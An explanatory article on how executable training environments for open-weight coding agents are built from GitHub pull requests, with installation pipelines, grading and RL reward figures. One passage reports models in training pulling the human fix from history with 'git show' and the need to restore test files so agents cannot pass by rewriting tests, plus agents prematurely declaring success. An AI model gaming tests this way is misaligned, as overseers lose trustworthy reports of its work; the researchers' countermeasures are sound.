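# The scarcity of executable training environments for open-weight coding agents, and reliance on proprietary models

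## What is an executable training environment, and what does an agent learn from it?

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands, edit code and read the results. Usually, it is given a description of a fault in a program, and it looks for the cause and changes the source code to fix it. Developers train models for this work in executable environments. An executable environment is a snapshot of a software project's code (a repository) with the other software it needs installed and its tests ready to run. Most builders package it as a Docker image, a file from which any suitable machine can start an identical, isolated copy of the whole system. A task consists of an environment, a written problem, and tests that decide whether a change solves the problem.

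These environments are hard to produce in quantity. Since 2024, researchers have named the shortage as a main reason agents built on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed agents built on proprietary models, which outsiders can use only through the owner's product or API. How well the shortage explains that gap depends on what an environment contains and what a model learns from it, and a single repair illustrates both.

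### One issue, from report to reward

Astropy is a Python library for astronomers that can read QDP files, a plain-text format for tables of data. A user reported on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code, that Astropy accepted the command `READ SERR 1 2` in such a file but crashed on `read serr 1 2`, although QDP ignores case. GitHub calls a report like this an issue. A developer answered with a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and the project merged it. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned the issue and pull request into astropy-14365, one of the 2,294 tasks in its benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, a later selection of 500 human-checked tasks, became the field's common benchmark. Researchers report a model's resolve rate on it, the share of tasks solved, normally in a single attempt.

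The conversion starts from the base commit, the state of the repository before the developer's change. Astropy's snapshots in the benchmark average about 1,800 files and 800,000 lines. The problem text consists of the issue's title and body, plus comments posted before the developer's first commit, since later comments might give away the answer. Jimenez and colleagues then split the developer's change by file path. Edits to test files form the test patch, which the agent never sees, and all other edits form the gold patch, the developer's solution.

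The gold patch here changes two lines of one file. One change makes the pattern that recognises each line of a QDP file ignore case. The other makes Astropy accept `no` as well as `NO`, the format's mark for a missing value. The issue does not mention `NO`. *Bug Report Specification Refinement with Trajectory Guidance for Automated Program Repair* (Fahim, Rafi et al., 2026) uses this case to show how a bug report can describe a symptom and leave out part of what the repair has to cover.

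Next, the builders have to make the snapshot run. Jimenez and colleagues did this by hand for each release version of each project, reading the documentation to find the right Python version, dependencies and installation command. The SWE-bench project page now describes one Docker image per task, with the repository installed at the base commit. The builders then apply the test patch and run the tests before and after applying the gold patch. For astropy-14365, one test went from failing to passing. This fail-to-pass test checks the repair. Eight others passed both times, and these pass-to-pass tests check that the repair doesn't introduce new faults. The median task in the benchmark has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

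Now the agent can start. A language model only produces text, so a program called a scaffold carries its commands to the container and feeds the output back. Scaffolds vary a good deal in what they offer. *SWE-MILE* (2026) contrasts SWE-agent, which has purpose-built tools for searching, viewing, editing and testing, with mini-SWE-agent, which provides nothing but Bash, the ordinary Linux command line. The full record of an attempt is a trajectory, which Fahim and colleagues write as

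τ = ⟨(t₁, a₁, o₁), …, (tₙ, aₙ, oₙ)⟩

where each t is a thought that the model wrote down, a the action it took and o the output it observed.

*Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) prints excerpts from two attempts at the Astropy issue, one from early and one from late in the training of the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. The early attempt took ten steps. The agent gave Astropy the lower-case command and reproduced the error from the issue. In its written reasoning, it considered the flag that the gold patch uses but rejected it because the flag would affect the whole pattern. It then made only the command part of the pattern case-insensitive, ran the existing test file, saw eight tests pass and declared the fix complete. The late attempt took 32 steps. The agent applied the flag to the whole pattern, also changed the comparison with `NO`, and wrote its own edge-case checks, including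 one for a lower-case `no`, before submitting.

Grading follows a fixed routine. The grader restores the base commit, applies the hidden test patch, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. The task counts as solved only if every fail-to-pass and every pass-to-pass test passes, and a test missing from the log counts as failed. The late patch passed nine out of nine. The early one passed eight, and the test it failed was the fail-to-pass test. Zhang and colleagues made these two attempts to measure the model, but the repair tasks they train on work the same way: the reward is 1 if verification passes and 0 if it does not. Eight tests out of nine earn as much as none. (An attempt that runs out of time or tokens still goes to the grader, and a success then earns 0.8.)

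An earlier failed attempt at the same issue shows what the pass-to-pass tests are for. Claude 2, a proprietary model from 2023, received the issue and the relevant file but could not run any code. It replaced the upper-case command in the pattern with a lower-case one, so Astropy would have accepted `read serr` but rejected `READ SERR`. The patch broke tests that had passed before.

The container must also hide the human-written fix from the agent. Zhang and colleagues found that their models used `git show`, a command that displays past and stored changes, to get the fix from the repository's history. They deleted the history that exposed fixes, and they restore protected test files before each grading so that an agent cannot pass by rewriting the tests.

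### What a pull request lacks

GitHub holds an enormous number of pull requests, each pairing some statement of a problem with a human solution. Jimenez and colleagues tried using this data for training without containers. Alongside the benchmark, they published a training split of 19,008 instances, drawn from issues and pull requests in 37 other Python repositories, and built no environments for them. They got so many because they did not require a pull request to change any tests.

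Jimenez and colleagues used this material to train SWE-Llama, two versions of the open-weight model CodeLlama. The model received the issue and the files that the developer had edited, and learned to output the gold patch. About 10,000 examples remained after overlong ones were removed. The larger SWE-Llama solved 3.97% of the benchmark when it was given the right files at test time, close to Claude 2's 4.8%. When a simple keyword search chose the files instead, its score fell to 0.70%, against 1.96% for Claude 2. Jimenez and colleagues suspect that the training format taught SWE-Llama to edit every file it was given, because every file in training had needed an edit.

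That failure points to the first thing a pull request leaves out, which is the work that led to the change. A pull request records the developer's final code but not the searching, the reproduction of the error, the wrong guesses and the test runs, which are most of what an agent does. For the Astropy issue, the training example would be two changed lines, with no record of how anyone came to look at `NO`.

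Data without an executable environment also lacks a way to judge solutions that differ from the gold patch, which is only one of several correct repairs for most faults. In a task from Django, a web framework, the issue requested a setting to hide a button in the administration pages. The developer restructured a function to add it, while SWE-Llama produced a much smaller edit that looks quite different and passes all five tests. Comparing its text with the gold patch would have marked it down. The same comparison might have rated Claude 2's Astropy patch too highly, because it edits a plausible line in the right file, but the patch is plainly wrong and fails the tests. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) argues that data without environments or tests leave a model to learn from the surface form of code, or from rewards based on superficial similarity between strings.

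### Imitating the attempts that passed

An agent can learn from an environment with tests in two ways. The simpler is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In the procedure Yang and colleagues describe, researchers run an agent on a set of tasks with a strong model, the teacher, and record every trajectory. They discard the trajectories that failed the tests and train a weaker model, the student, to reproduce the rest. They then measure the student on separate tasks. The teacher can be the student itself, but in the early work it was usually a stronger proprietary model.

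The tests filter out many attempts. Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the teacher model, make 17,906 attempts at 8,686 tasks, and 36% succeeded. They then kept at most three trajectories per task, because tasks that the teacher solves repeatedly tend to be easy, and too many trajectories from easy tasks made the student model worse. Training on the remaining 5,016 trajectories raised the open-weight Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B's score on SWE-bench Verified by 33.4 percentage points, to 40.2%.

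Some of what a student learns this way is elementary. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted how often an agent repeated the same action three times in a row. Before training, their 32-billion-parameter model did this in 29.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Fine-tuning on 491 successful trajectories reduced the looping in nearly every setting they measured, and the model's resolve rate rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. A large part of the early gain may therefore come from learning to act as an agent rather than from learning more about software.

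The method discards failed attempts, so the student model has no examples of failure to learn from. It also trains the student on whole trajectories, including unnecessary steps, as long as the final patch passed its tests.

### Learning from the difference between attempts

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses the failures as well. The model in training makes its own attempts, and the test results reward them. A widely used version, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times and scores every attempt against the others in its group. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

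Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes the text the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Zhang and colleagues apply the same advantage to every token the model wrote during the attempt, from the first search command to the final submission. Command output is used only as context.

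If two of eight attempts at a task succeed, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training moves the model strongly towards what it did in the two successful attempts and slightly away from what it did in each of the six failures.

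If all eight attempts fail, the mean is 0 and every reward equals it, so every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and all eight advantages come out as 0. If all eight attempts succeed, the mean is 1 and the numerators are again 0. In both cases, eight full attempts at the task produce no update to the model.

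| Successes in 8 attempts | Mean reward | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none occurred | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none occurred |

Zhang and colleagues use a similar formula, which subtracts the mean of the other seven rewards from each attempt's reward and omits the division. With two successes in eight attempts, each success gets about +0.86 and each failure about −0.29. All eight attempts still get zero when they have the same outcome.

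A high-signal task is one that the model in training solves some of the time, with tests that distinguish its good attempts from its bad ones. Whether a task is high-signal therefore depends on the model. A repair that a small model always fails may be ideal for a larger model and too easy to be useful for an even larger one.

A collection can contain four or more times as many environments as a given model can learn from at a given moment. Before training, Zhang and colleagues screened 4,886 publicly available repair tasks with eight attempts each. In 3,157 of them no attempt succeeded, in 349 all eight did, and 114 would not run properly. Only 1,266, about a quarter, had the mixed results that a model can learn from. In a further batch of 3,020, the mixed share was 14%. The screening used a faster model than the ones they later trained, so these shares are approximate for the trained models.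 Early in the training of Qwen3.8-27B, an attempt at a repair task took about 55,000 tokens, including command output, so eight failed attempts used more than 400,000. In response, Zhang and colleagues sample most often from tasks with a success rate around a quarter and reserve a fixed fifth of the sampling for tasks the model has never solved.

With that arrangement, Qwen3.8-27B rose from 70.2% to 79.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Its attempts at repair tasks also grew longer, from an average of 47 steps in the first twenty rounds of training to 62 in the last twenty or so. This fits the two Astropy trajectories, though the sampler's preference for harder tasks may account for some of the increase. The improvement in score can't be attributed to repair environments alone, because the training also included office, terminal and feature-building tasks. With the same general method, an older model,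 Qwen3.5-27B, improved only from 67.4% to 68.6%, a change that could easily be chance.

### The claim about proprietary models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. If its training data and environments are public too, it is also an open-data model. SWE-agent-LM-32B, which Yang and colleagues trained, is open-data for its agent training because they released the tasks, environments and trajectories along with the weights. A company can also publish a model's weights but keep its environments private. A shortage of public environments therefore hampers a university group directly, but doesn't necessarily hamper a company that has built a private collection, even if that company gives its weights away.

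In the paper that introduced SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 tasks with environments, Pan and colleagues made the original claim that progress in coding agents had suffered from "a reliance on proprietary models", with little research on improving the underlying model. Most successful agents wrapped GPT-4 or Claude in carefully designed prompts and workflows, whereas researchers had improved models for chat, mathematics and web navigation through further training. Pan and colleagues blamed the difference on the lack of suitable training environments. They knew of no public dataset that combined real repository-level problems, working environments and a portion for training.

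Yang and colleagues repeated the diagnosis a few months later, this time emphasizing training data. They wrote that the most effective agents still ran on proprietary models because work on open ones was "bottlenecked by the lack of large-scale, high-quality training data". Their notion of data included environments. SWE-Gym and similar collections were already available, but they complained that these were too small and took too much labour and storage to extend.

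Both statements combine two observations with a causal link. The observations were accurate at the time. In the comparison that Yang and colleagues compiled, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 58.2% of SWE-bench Verified, and the best open-weight models before their own solved 34.4%. It is harder to establish that the shortage of environments caused this gap. Both groups showed that an open-weight model improves a great deal once it has environments to learn from, as expected if the claim is true. But their best single-attempt results came from imitating Claude and GPT-4o, so the gains reflect the teacher models as well as the environments. Scaffolds also affect the scores. In the same comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% with SWE-agent and 53.0% with OpenHands, a difference nearly as large as the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the open-weight models.

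In the SWE-Gym paper, Pan and colleagues stopped at 491 trajectories because they had run out of money for sampling, though many of their 2,438 tasks were still available. Performance was still rising at that point, and they say the computing budget limited their model, not the number of tasks.

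## Why do so few pull requests become usable environments?

SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks are very few compared with the number of pull requests on GitHub. The fullest record of what happens to the rest is *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), from the cloud-computing company Nebius. *SWE-rebench V2* started with 29.5 million pull requests in 145,000 repositories and ended with 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages, or about one task for every 920 pull requests.

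| Stage | Pull requests left | Share kept from the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from GitHub | 29.5 million | – |
| Add or change tests | 8.6 million | 29% |
| Also link to an issue | 805,598 | 9.4% |
| Belong to a repository that passes the filters | 583,809 | 72% |
| Run, with at least one fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 7.1% |
| Have an issue that three model judges find clear | 33,049 | 80% |
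| Give the same test results in three runs | 32,079 | 97% |

The steps before installation shrink the pool of pull requests about fifty-fold. Installing the software and running its tests shrinks it another fourteen-fold, and the last two checks remove a little over a fifth of what remains. The early steps need few resources because a program only has to read records, but installation requires a language model, a container and often a long wait for each repository.

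### What the records rule out

Badertdinov and colleagues started with GitHub Archive, a public log of activity on GitHub. They joined its records of issues and pull requests, then cloned the repositories and took the code changes from those local copies, because GitHub limits how many requests a program can send.

Seven in ten pull requests touch no test file, so even a good change comes without a fail-to-pass test. The project's existing tests passed before the change and normally pass after it, so they can't show whether an agent has solved the problem. The pipeline identifies test files by checking for "test" or "e2e" (end-to-end) in the file's path. Taken literally, this rule would also match `latest.py`. It misses tests written inside ordinary source files, as Rust allows, so a later step looks for those and labels them.

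The next requirement, a linked issue, causes the largest of the early losses. Builders want the issue because someone wrote it before the solution existed, so it makes a natural problem statement. Of the pull requests with tests, fewer than one in ten also links to an issue. The pipeline counts a link only if the title or description of the pull request mentions resolving the issue. A developer who fixes a fault right after noticing it may never open an issue, and a team that discusses faults in a chat leaves nothing on GitHub to link to.

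The repository filter reduces installation work. In widely used languages such as Python, Java and Go, a repository needs at least 25 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity) and 15 closed issues. In rarer languages, ten stars and one closed issue are enough. Candidate tasks are concentrated in busy projects. In Python, 2,144 of 10,548 repositories contain 82% of the candidates, so the filter avoids four-fifths of the installation work and loses less than a fifth of the candidates.

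Licences exclude some projects altogether. A Docker image contains a full copy of the code, and making a repository public doesn't by itself give others the right to republish it. Badertdinov and colleagues therefore accept only permissive licences, which allow nearly any reuse. Their funnel doesn't list the loss to licences separately.

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), an earlier, Python-only version of the pipeline, had stricter rules about individual pull requests. It began with about 450,000 issue-linked pull requests from permissively licensed projects and dropped those that resolved several issues, changed more than 15 files, or answered an issue of ten characters or fewer. These rules and the requirement for tests left about 153,400 candidates. Of these, 21,336 (14%) became tasks, compared with 5.5% in the later, multilingual pipeline.

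### Installing a repository without a human

Jimenez and colleagues installed their few projects by hand. That is impractical for 21,692 repositories, so SWE-rebench V2 uses a coding agent, the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B running in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold.

The agent starts in a container that already holds the language and common build tools. Some languages have several containers, such as those for Java 11, 17 and 21. The agent reads the README and the build files, tries to install the project, reads the errors and tries again. It also reads the project's continuous-integration files, which are scripts that the project's servers run to install and test every proposed change. When it succeeds, it writes a recipe containing the installation commands that worked, in order, and a command that runs the whole test suite and prints each test's name and result. The pipeline then reruns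 the recipe to confirm that it is reproducible.

Continuous-integration files are a particularly good source of installation instructions, because a machine has to be able to run them. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev, 2025) measured how much they help an installation agent, SetUpAgent. The agent obtained working environments for 44 repositories with all its sources, 33 with only the continuous-integration files, and 15 with only text files such as READMEs. When it couldn't revise its commands after an error, the number fell to 11.

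Once a project is installed, its test results still have to be parsed. Test programs print results in many formats, with at least three in common use among C++ projects alone. SWE-rebench V2 has a language model write a log parser for each repository. The parser is a short Python function that turns the raw output into a list of tests marked passed, failed or skipped. If it fails on other logs from the same project, the model writes a new one, up to five times. In Scala, the order and names of tests in the printed output can change between runs, so the pipeline uses structured report files instead.

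Then, as in SWE-bench, the pipeline runs the tests before and after applying the gold patch, and it keeps the candidate as a task only if at least one test goes from failing to passing. In compiled languages, the recipe must rebuild the program between the two runs. Otherwise the second run would test the old program, and the gold patch would seem to have no effect.

Of the 21,692 repositories, 4,006 (18%) produced at least one task that passed this check, but only 7% of candidates passed, as the table shows. If those 4,006 repositories had the average number of candidates, they had about 108,000 in total, of which 41,349 passed. So more than half of the candidates seem to fail even where the software installs.

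Some pull requests probably fail because the agent installs each repository only once, at the snapshot belonging to its newest task, and the pipeline reuses that recipe for every other task from the project. The collection spans 2014 to 2025, and a recipe for last year's version of a project may not work for one from 2017. In the Python version of the pipeline, Badertdinov and colleagues instead grouped tasks by release, so all tasks from version 1.2 of a project shared one recipe and those from version 1.3 shared another. They found a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of repositories. Vergopoulos and colleagues tried to recreate historically correct environments and succeeded for 20–30% of repositories and 55–75% of the instances within those repositories.

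### Why installation fails

Most software depends on other people's software, which keeps changing after the project's own code has stopped. A Python project often names a package it needs without specifying the version, so the installer fetches a recent release, which may lack a function that the old code calls. The developers had the right version installed when they made the change, but they didn't record which one it was. Badertdinov and colleagues therefore record the exact version of every package once an installation works. A finished Docker image also preserves those versions, but a test that fetches something from the internet can still break later.

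Missing and conflicting dependencies cause most of the failures in the best recent breakdown. In *HerAgent*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) had two researchers assign a cause to each of 904 failed installations by their own agent. In 45.6% of them, something the project needed was missing. For instance, the data-analysis library pandas couldn't be built without a build tool called `mesonpy`. Another 17.5% were conflicts, such as a project that required incompatible versions of the web framework Flask.

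Some dependencies lie outside the language's own package system. Li and colleagues describe a Python package for playing sound that installed without errors but failed at first use because it relies on an operating system audio library that was missing. Missing system software of this kind caused 6.3% of the failures, and unsuitable versions of a language or build tool caused another 4.6%. A quarter of the failures came from the agent's mistakes rather than the project's dependencies. The agent had either written a faulty script or called the tests incorrectly. In one project, it ran the test program on a template file that still had a placeholder where a name should go, which the program reported as a syntax error.

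An error can also appear long after the mistake that caused it. DataHub, a data catalogue, has a web interface that runs on Node, a system for executing JavaScript. In one attempt that Li and colleagues trace, the agent's seventh command successfully installed Node 17. That release includes a new version of an encryption library, which no longer supports an old hashing method that the interface requires. The error appeared only at command 14, when the agent tried to start the interface. Undoing the previous command doesn't fix such an error, and starting over discards all the steps that worked. Li and colleagues' own agent groups its commands into stages, saves the container after each stage, and can return to the stage where the error began.

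Each setup error can take many minutes to discover. *Speculative Forking* (Shi, Zhong et al., 2026) describes an agent that tried to install FrostDB, a database written in Go, in a container without Go. The failure took 19.3 minutes to appear, and the corrected version took another 9.1 minutes to run.

The difficulty depends heavily on the programming language. Go has one standard tool for fetching packages, building and testing. C projects use CMake, Make, Autotools or a custom build system, and often depend on libraries that must already be installed. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, the RepoLaunch agent succeeded on 40% of Go tasks, taking 13 minutes on average, and on 10% of C tasks, taking 83 minutes. *SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) got a working container for 41% of its Python candidates, 27% of the Java ones and 9.5% of the C++ ones. It ended with 11,133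 tasks from 137,048 candidates, or 8%, close to the yield of SWE-rebench V2 from the same starting point.

Stronger models still succeed more often in some languages than in others. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had several models build environments for the same 320 pull requests. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 95% of those in Python and 52.5% of those in C and C++. *EnvPilot* (2026), which presents another recent installation agent, attributes most of the agent's 25 failures to language versions and build tools, and a further 16% to compiling extensions. The agent once mistook the source code of PHP, which is written in C, for a Go project.

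### Vague issues and unstable tests

A repository that runs can still make a poor task if the issue doesn't explain what to fix. The Astropy report, which never mentions `NO`, is a mild example. For SWE-rebench V2, three open-weight models score how well each issue specifies the problem, given the human solution and its tests. The pipeline keeps a task only if all three rate the specification adequate, which removes 8,300 tasks.

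The judges are lenient, so there are probably many more vague issues than that. Badertdinov and colleagues tested various prompts on 1,699 SWE-bench tasks that human annotators had already scored. With the prompt they chose, 83% of the issues a judge flagged as vague were also vague according to the annotators, but the judge caught only about one in ten of the vague issues. They preferred this prompt to one that caught more vague issues but also rejected more good tasks. Three judges, each with a veto, should catch more than one does. V2 also labels the remaining tasks for other suspected faults, such as tests that require a function name the issue doesn't mention.

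An unstable test can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code. It may depend on timing, random numbers or a website being up. Such a test would make an agent's reward depend on chance, so the pipeline runs every candidate three times and drops any whose results change. This removes only 970 tasks. Three runs can still miss an unstable test, since one that fails once in a hundred runs has a 97% chance of passing all three.

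### What ten attempts buy

More spending could most obviously reduce the fourteen-fold loss at installation. In SWE-rebench V2, the agent gets one attempt per repository. Badertdinov and colleagues measured the effect of allowing more attempts, using 103 tasks from existing benchmarks, each from a different repository. Just over half were in Python and the rest were in nine other languages. People had already written working installation instructions for all 103. An attempt counted as a success only if it produced exactly the same set of fail-to-pass tests as the human installation.

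They compared agents against a fixed procedure in which a model reads a set list of files, writes the installation commands and corrects them using the error logs. Each method had ten independent attempts at every task. The table shows the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Method | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed procedure | 12.1% | 14.2% | 14.9% | 15.7% |
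| Agent with Qwen3-Coder-30B | 17.4% | 30.5% | 36.9% | 46.1% |
| Agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.3% | 37.3% | 46.6% | 59.8% |
| Agent with Qwen3-Coder-480B | 27.1% | 44.4% | 52.2% | 62.7% |

Repeating the fixed procedure hardly helps, because it reads the same files in the same order each time and won't find an answer that isn't in them. An agent can search differently on each attempt. Even with a model one-sixteenth the size of the largest one, an agent beats the fixed procedure on the first try.

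Repetition also has limits for agents. The best agent succeeded on 27.1% of tasks with one attempt and 62.7% with ten. If every attempt at every task had the same 27.1% chance, ten attempts would succeed on about 96% of tasks (1 − 0.729¹⁰). The actual figure is lower because the agent installs some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Still, its success rate rose by ten percentage points between the fifth attempt and the tenth. Li and colleagues saw a similar mixture with a newer model, GPT-5.4. Their agent installed 25 of 54 repositories on all three attempts, 24 on one or two, and 5 on none.

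Extra attempts help only if something can pick out the successful one. The experiment on 103 tasks had an answer key, but someone building environments from new repositories has none. Shi and colleagues ran five copies of an agent in parallel and accepted the first environment that any copy declared finished. The success rate rose only from 22.2% to 24.8%, because agents often declare success too early. It reached 29.9% when they gave the parallel attempts different starting points, such as a different base image or policy on package versions.

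A mining pipeline is in a better position because it has the gold patch and can discard any environment without a fail-to-pass test. This check is less strict than the answer key, since an incomplete installation might run some of the right tests and miss others, but it catches plainly broken environments.

Badertdinov and colleagues say they made one installation attempt per repository as a compromise between cost and yield. The model calls for installation cost them about $1,900, so ten attempts at every repository would have cost about $19,000, plus the computing to build the containers and run the tests. In the experiment, ten attempts solved 2.3 times as many tasks as one. If that ratio held for the full collection, it would have had about 74,000 tasks instead of 32,079. The real gain would probably be smaller, because all 103 test repositories were known to be installable, while some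 of the 21,692 repositories surely depend on packages that no longer exist. Even 74,000 would be only one task for every 400 pull requests, because retries can't supply missing tests or issues.

A better model also costs more per attempt. Shi and colleagues' full system, which adds prepared repairs to the parallel attempts, succeeded on 58.4% of 334 tasks with GPT-5.5, at about $3.12 a task. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it succeeded on 30.8%, at about five cents a task. At the higher price, a single pass over the 21,692 repositories would cost roughly $68,000, which is a small expense for a large AI company but not for most university groups.

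The highest success rates need careful interpretation because studies define success differently. Li and colleagues reached 94% on 420 Python repositories using GPT-5.4 with three attempts, but the benchmark only required the test program to find and list the tests. Shi and colleagues required working fail-to-pass tests, which a training task needs.

Chen and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team had a much higher success rate with a bigger budget and a different standard of proof. They started with 33.3 million pull requests, about as many as Nebius, and filtered them to about a million candidates. Their agent then produced working environments for 75.9% of these, compared with 7% for Nebius. It builds each pull request separately instead of reusing one recipe per repository. It can switch the code between its faulty and repaired states, and whenever its test script doesn't distinguish between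 them, it gets that result back and tries again, for up to 100 turns. On a separate set of pull requests, this loop raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94%. The team had also trained a model for the job on its successful builds.

The acceptance test was easier to pass, though. A single script has to fail on the faulty code and succeed on the repaired code. If the developers' tests won't run easily, the agent may write one itself, which SWE-rebench V2 doesn't allow. The same model separately checks each script and rejects any that only searches the source file for the new lines. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the resulting tests don't match the problem description and that some containers don't meet the stated requirements. It is hard to know how much of the tenfold difference comes from persistence and how much from the looser standard. But the 7% in the Nebius funnel clearly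 reflects how much Nebius chose to spend and what it chose to accept, and many of the rejected pull requests could have been made to run.

### Software that doesn't fit in one container

The pipelines exclude some software by design, so more attempts won't bring it in. SWE-rebench V2 packs each project into a single Docker container. Badertdinov and colleagues call this a limitation because many real systems consist of several programs running side by side, such as a web server, a database and a queue that passes jobs between them. An online shop's test suite might need all three running before its first test can start. A builder can describe such a setup, but then has to start the parts in the right order, fill the database with suitable data and reset everything before each of the thousands of attempts that training requires.

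Agents also have much more trouble installing these systems. The agent in *SetupX* (2026) set up 92% of 100 single repositories, but it fully completed only six of 22 families of repositories and at least mostly completed 17. Each family has a host project, its components and neighbouring services.

Other projects need resources that a public pipeline can't supply. SWE-rebench V2 instructs its agent to give up when a project requires credentials or a private package registry. Code that calls a paid service has the same problem. Machine-learning research code often needs a GPU. In *ResearchEnvBench* (2026), agents often built environments where the packages loaded and the GPU was visible, but the project's own training program crashed, typically because a compiled extension was missing. Li and colleagues warn that the four benchmarks they used may not represent software that needs credentials,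 paid services, GPUs or distributed systems, so the published success rates probably overstate the agents' abilities.

GitHub Archive records only public activity, so the 29.5 million pull requests include no private code, such as the software a bank or hospital writes for its own use. The tasks that remain come mostly from open-source code that one machine can install and test by itself. Python and Go each account for about a fifth of the SWE-rebench V2 tasks, and the median solution changes 34 lines in three files. An agent trained on such tasks gets little practice with faults in how two services interact.

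### Tasks from pull-request descriptions

Pull requests without a linked issue turned out to be the easiest to recover. Once a repository has a working recipe, every other pull request in it that comes with tests is a possible task that lacks only a problem statement. Badertdinov and colleagues collected these unlinked pull requests from repositories they had already installed and reused the recipes. This added more than 120,000 tasks, nearly four times as many as the main collection.

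A pull request describes a solution, not a problem. Its text might read "make the pattern case-insensitive", where an issue would have said that Astropy crashes on lower-case commands. So a language model writes a new problem statement from the description and the patch, with instructions not to reveal the answer, and a further step filters out suspicious cases. Some hints still remain, as only 77% of the tasks were clean in a check for leaks. Chen and colleagues similarly used the titles and descriptions of unlinked pull requests to build 90,571 environments.

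The 32,079 tasks in the main collection come with finished Docker images, while the 120,000 extra tasks come with installation recipes instead. Anyone who wants to train on the extra tasks has to build the environments first, and a recipe can stop working when a package it needs changes or disappears. The extra tasks also come from repositories already in the collection, so they don't expose an agent to new kinds of software.

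## How far has the mining of real repositories scaled, and at what cost?

SWE-Gym appeared in December 2024 with 2,438 tasks, and OpenSWE followed in March 2026 with 45,320. In those fifteen months, language-model agents took over the installation work that people had done by hand, and builders began drawing tasks from thousands of repositories instead of a dozen. Spending on model calls and machines also grew, and the OpenSWE project cost about $1.47 million.

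### Eleven repositories by hand

Pan and colleagues began SWE-Gym by searching for Python projects with hundreds of stars and pull requests and at least 100 contributors, and found 358. They used SWE-bench's extraction script to turn the projects' histories into 64,689 candidate tasks. They published these as SWE-Gym Raw, but none of the tasks had an environment.

The researchers picked 11 repositories with many candidate tasks each. For each version of a repository, they worked out the dependencies themselves from the configuration files, continuous-integration scripts and documentation of the time, so that one setup could serve many tasks. This took about 200 hours of their own time and 10,000 core-hours of computing (a core-hour is one processor core running for one hour). After validation, 2,438 tasks remained. Their Docker images fill 6 TB, or about 2.5 GB per task.

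The work grows with the number of repositories. The 2,438 tasks took two hundred hours, or five minutes each, but they came from just 11 repositories, which took about 18 hours each. At that rate, all 358 repositories would have taken some 6,500 hours, more than three years of full-time work for one person. Pan and colleagues kept the job manageable by choosing a few projects with long histories, but this made the collection narrow, with nearly a third of the tasks coming from one library, pandas.

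Pan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model, raising its score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%. They also trained a verifier, a second model that estimates whether an attempt has succeeded. When the agent made several attempts at each task and the verifier picked one, the score reached 32.0%. These scores are low by the standards of 2026, but they showed that a modest number of environments could greatly improve an open-weight model. The next step was to build more environments without spending 18 hours on each repository.

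### Recipes from a language model

SWE-rebench, from May 2025, has nearly nine times as many tasks as SWE-Gym. Its 21,336 tasks come from 3,468 repositories. Setting up that many repositories at SWE-Gym's pace would have taken about thirty years of full-time work. Badertdinov and colleagues gave this work to the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B, which followed a fixed procedure and wrote up to three candidate installation recipes per task.

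SWE-rebench also tried an interactive agent that worked inside the container. The agent sometimes installed projects that the fixed procedure couldn't, but it used far more computing, so SWE-rebench kept the fixed procedure for the full run. SWE-rebench V2 switched to agents.

Even the cheaper method needed a lot of infrastructure. A cluster built and tested the containers in parallel, using local copies of the package registries to avoid downloading the same libraries thousands of times. Badertdinov and colleagues developed their prompts on only 18 repositories, so the recipes probably suit some kinds of project better than others.

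Checking 21,336 tasks by hand was impractical, so Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on human judgements of SWE-bench tasks to label each new task for clarity, difficulty and the fairness of its tests. On 413 held-out examples, its clarity labels were correct 79% of the time, slightly below the 80% achievable by always choosing the most common label, which applied to 329 of the examples. The model did better than this kind of constant guess on difficulty (81% against 76%) and on the fairness of tests (67% against 56%). The labels are a rough aid for people choosing tasks, but they leave most of the quality problem unsolved.

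### Four agents and an exit code

*SWE-Factory* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among four agents. One explores the repository and notes versions and commands. Another writes the Dockerfile, a text file of instructions for building a Docker image. A third writes the script that runs the tests. The fourth runs everything, reads the log and tells the others what to revise. The system also stores every setup that worked, so a task from version 10.5 of a project can start from the setup for version 10.4.

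This system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small proprietary model, to produce valid tasks from 337 of 671 issues, at an average cost of 4.7 cents. If that average includes the failures, each valid task cost about nine cents. The issues came from 12 popular repositories in four languages, and the success rate would probably be lower for obscure projects.

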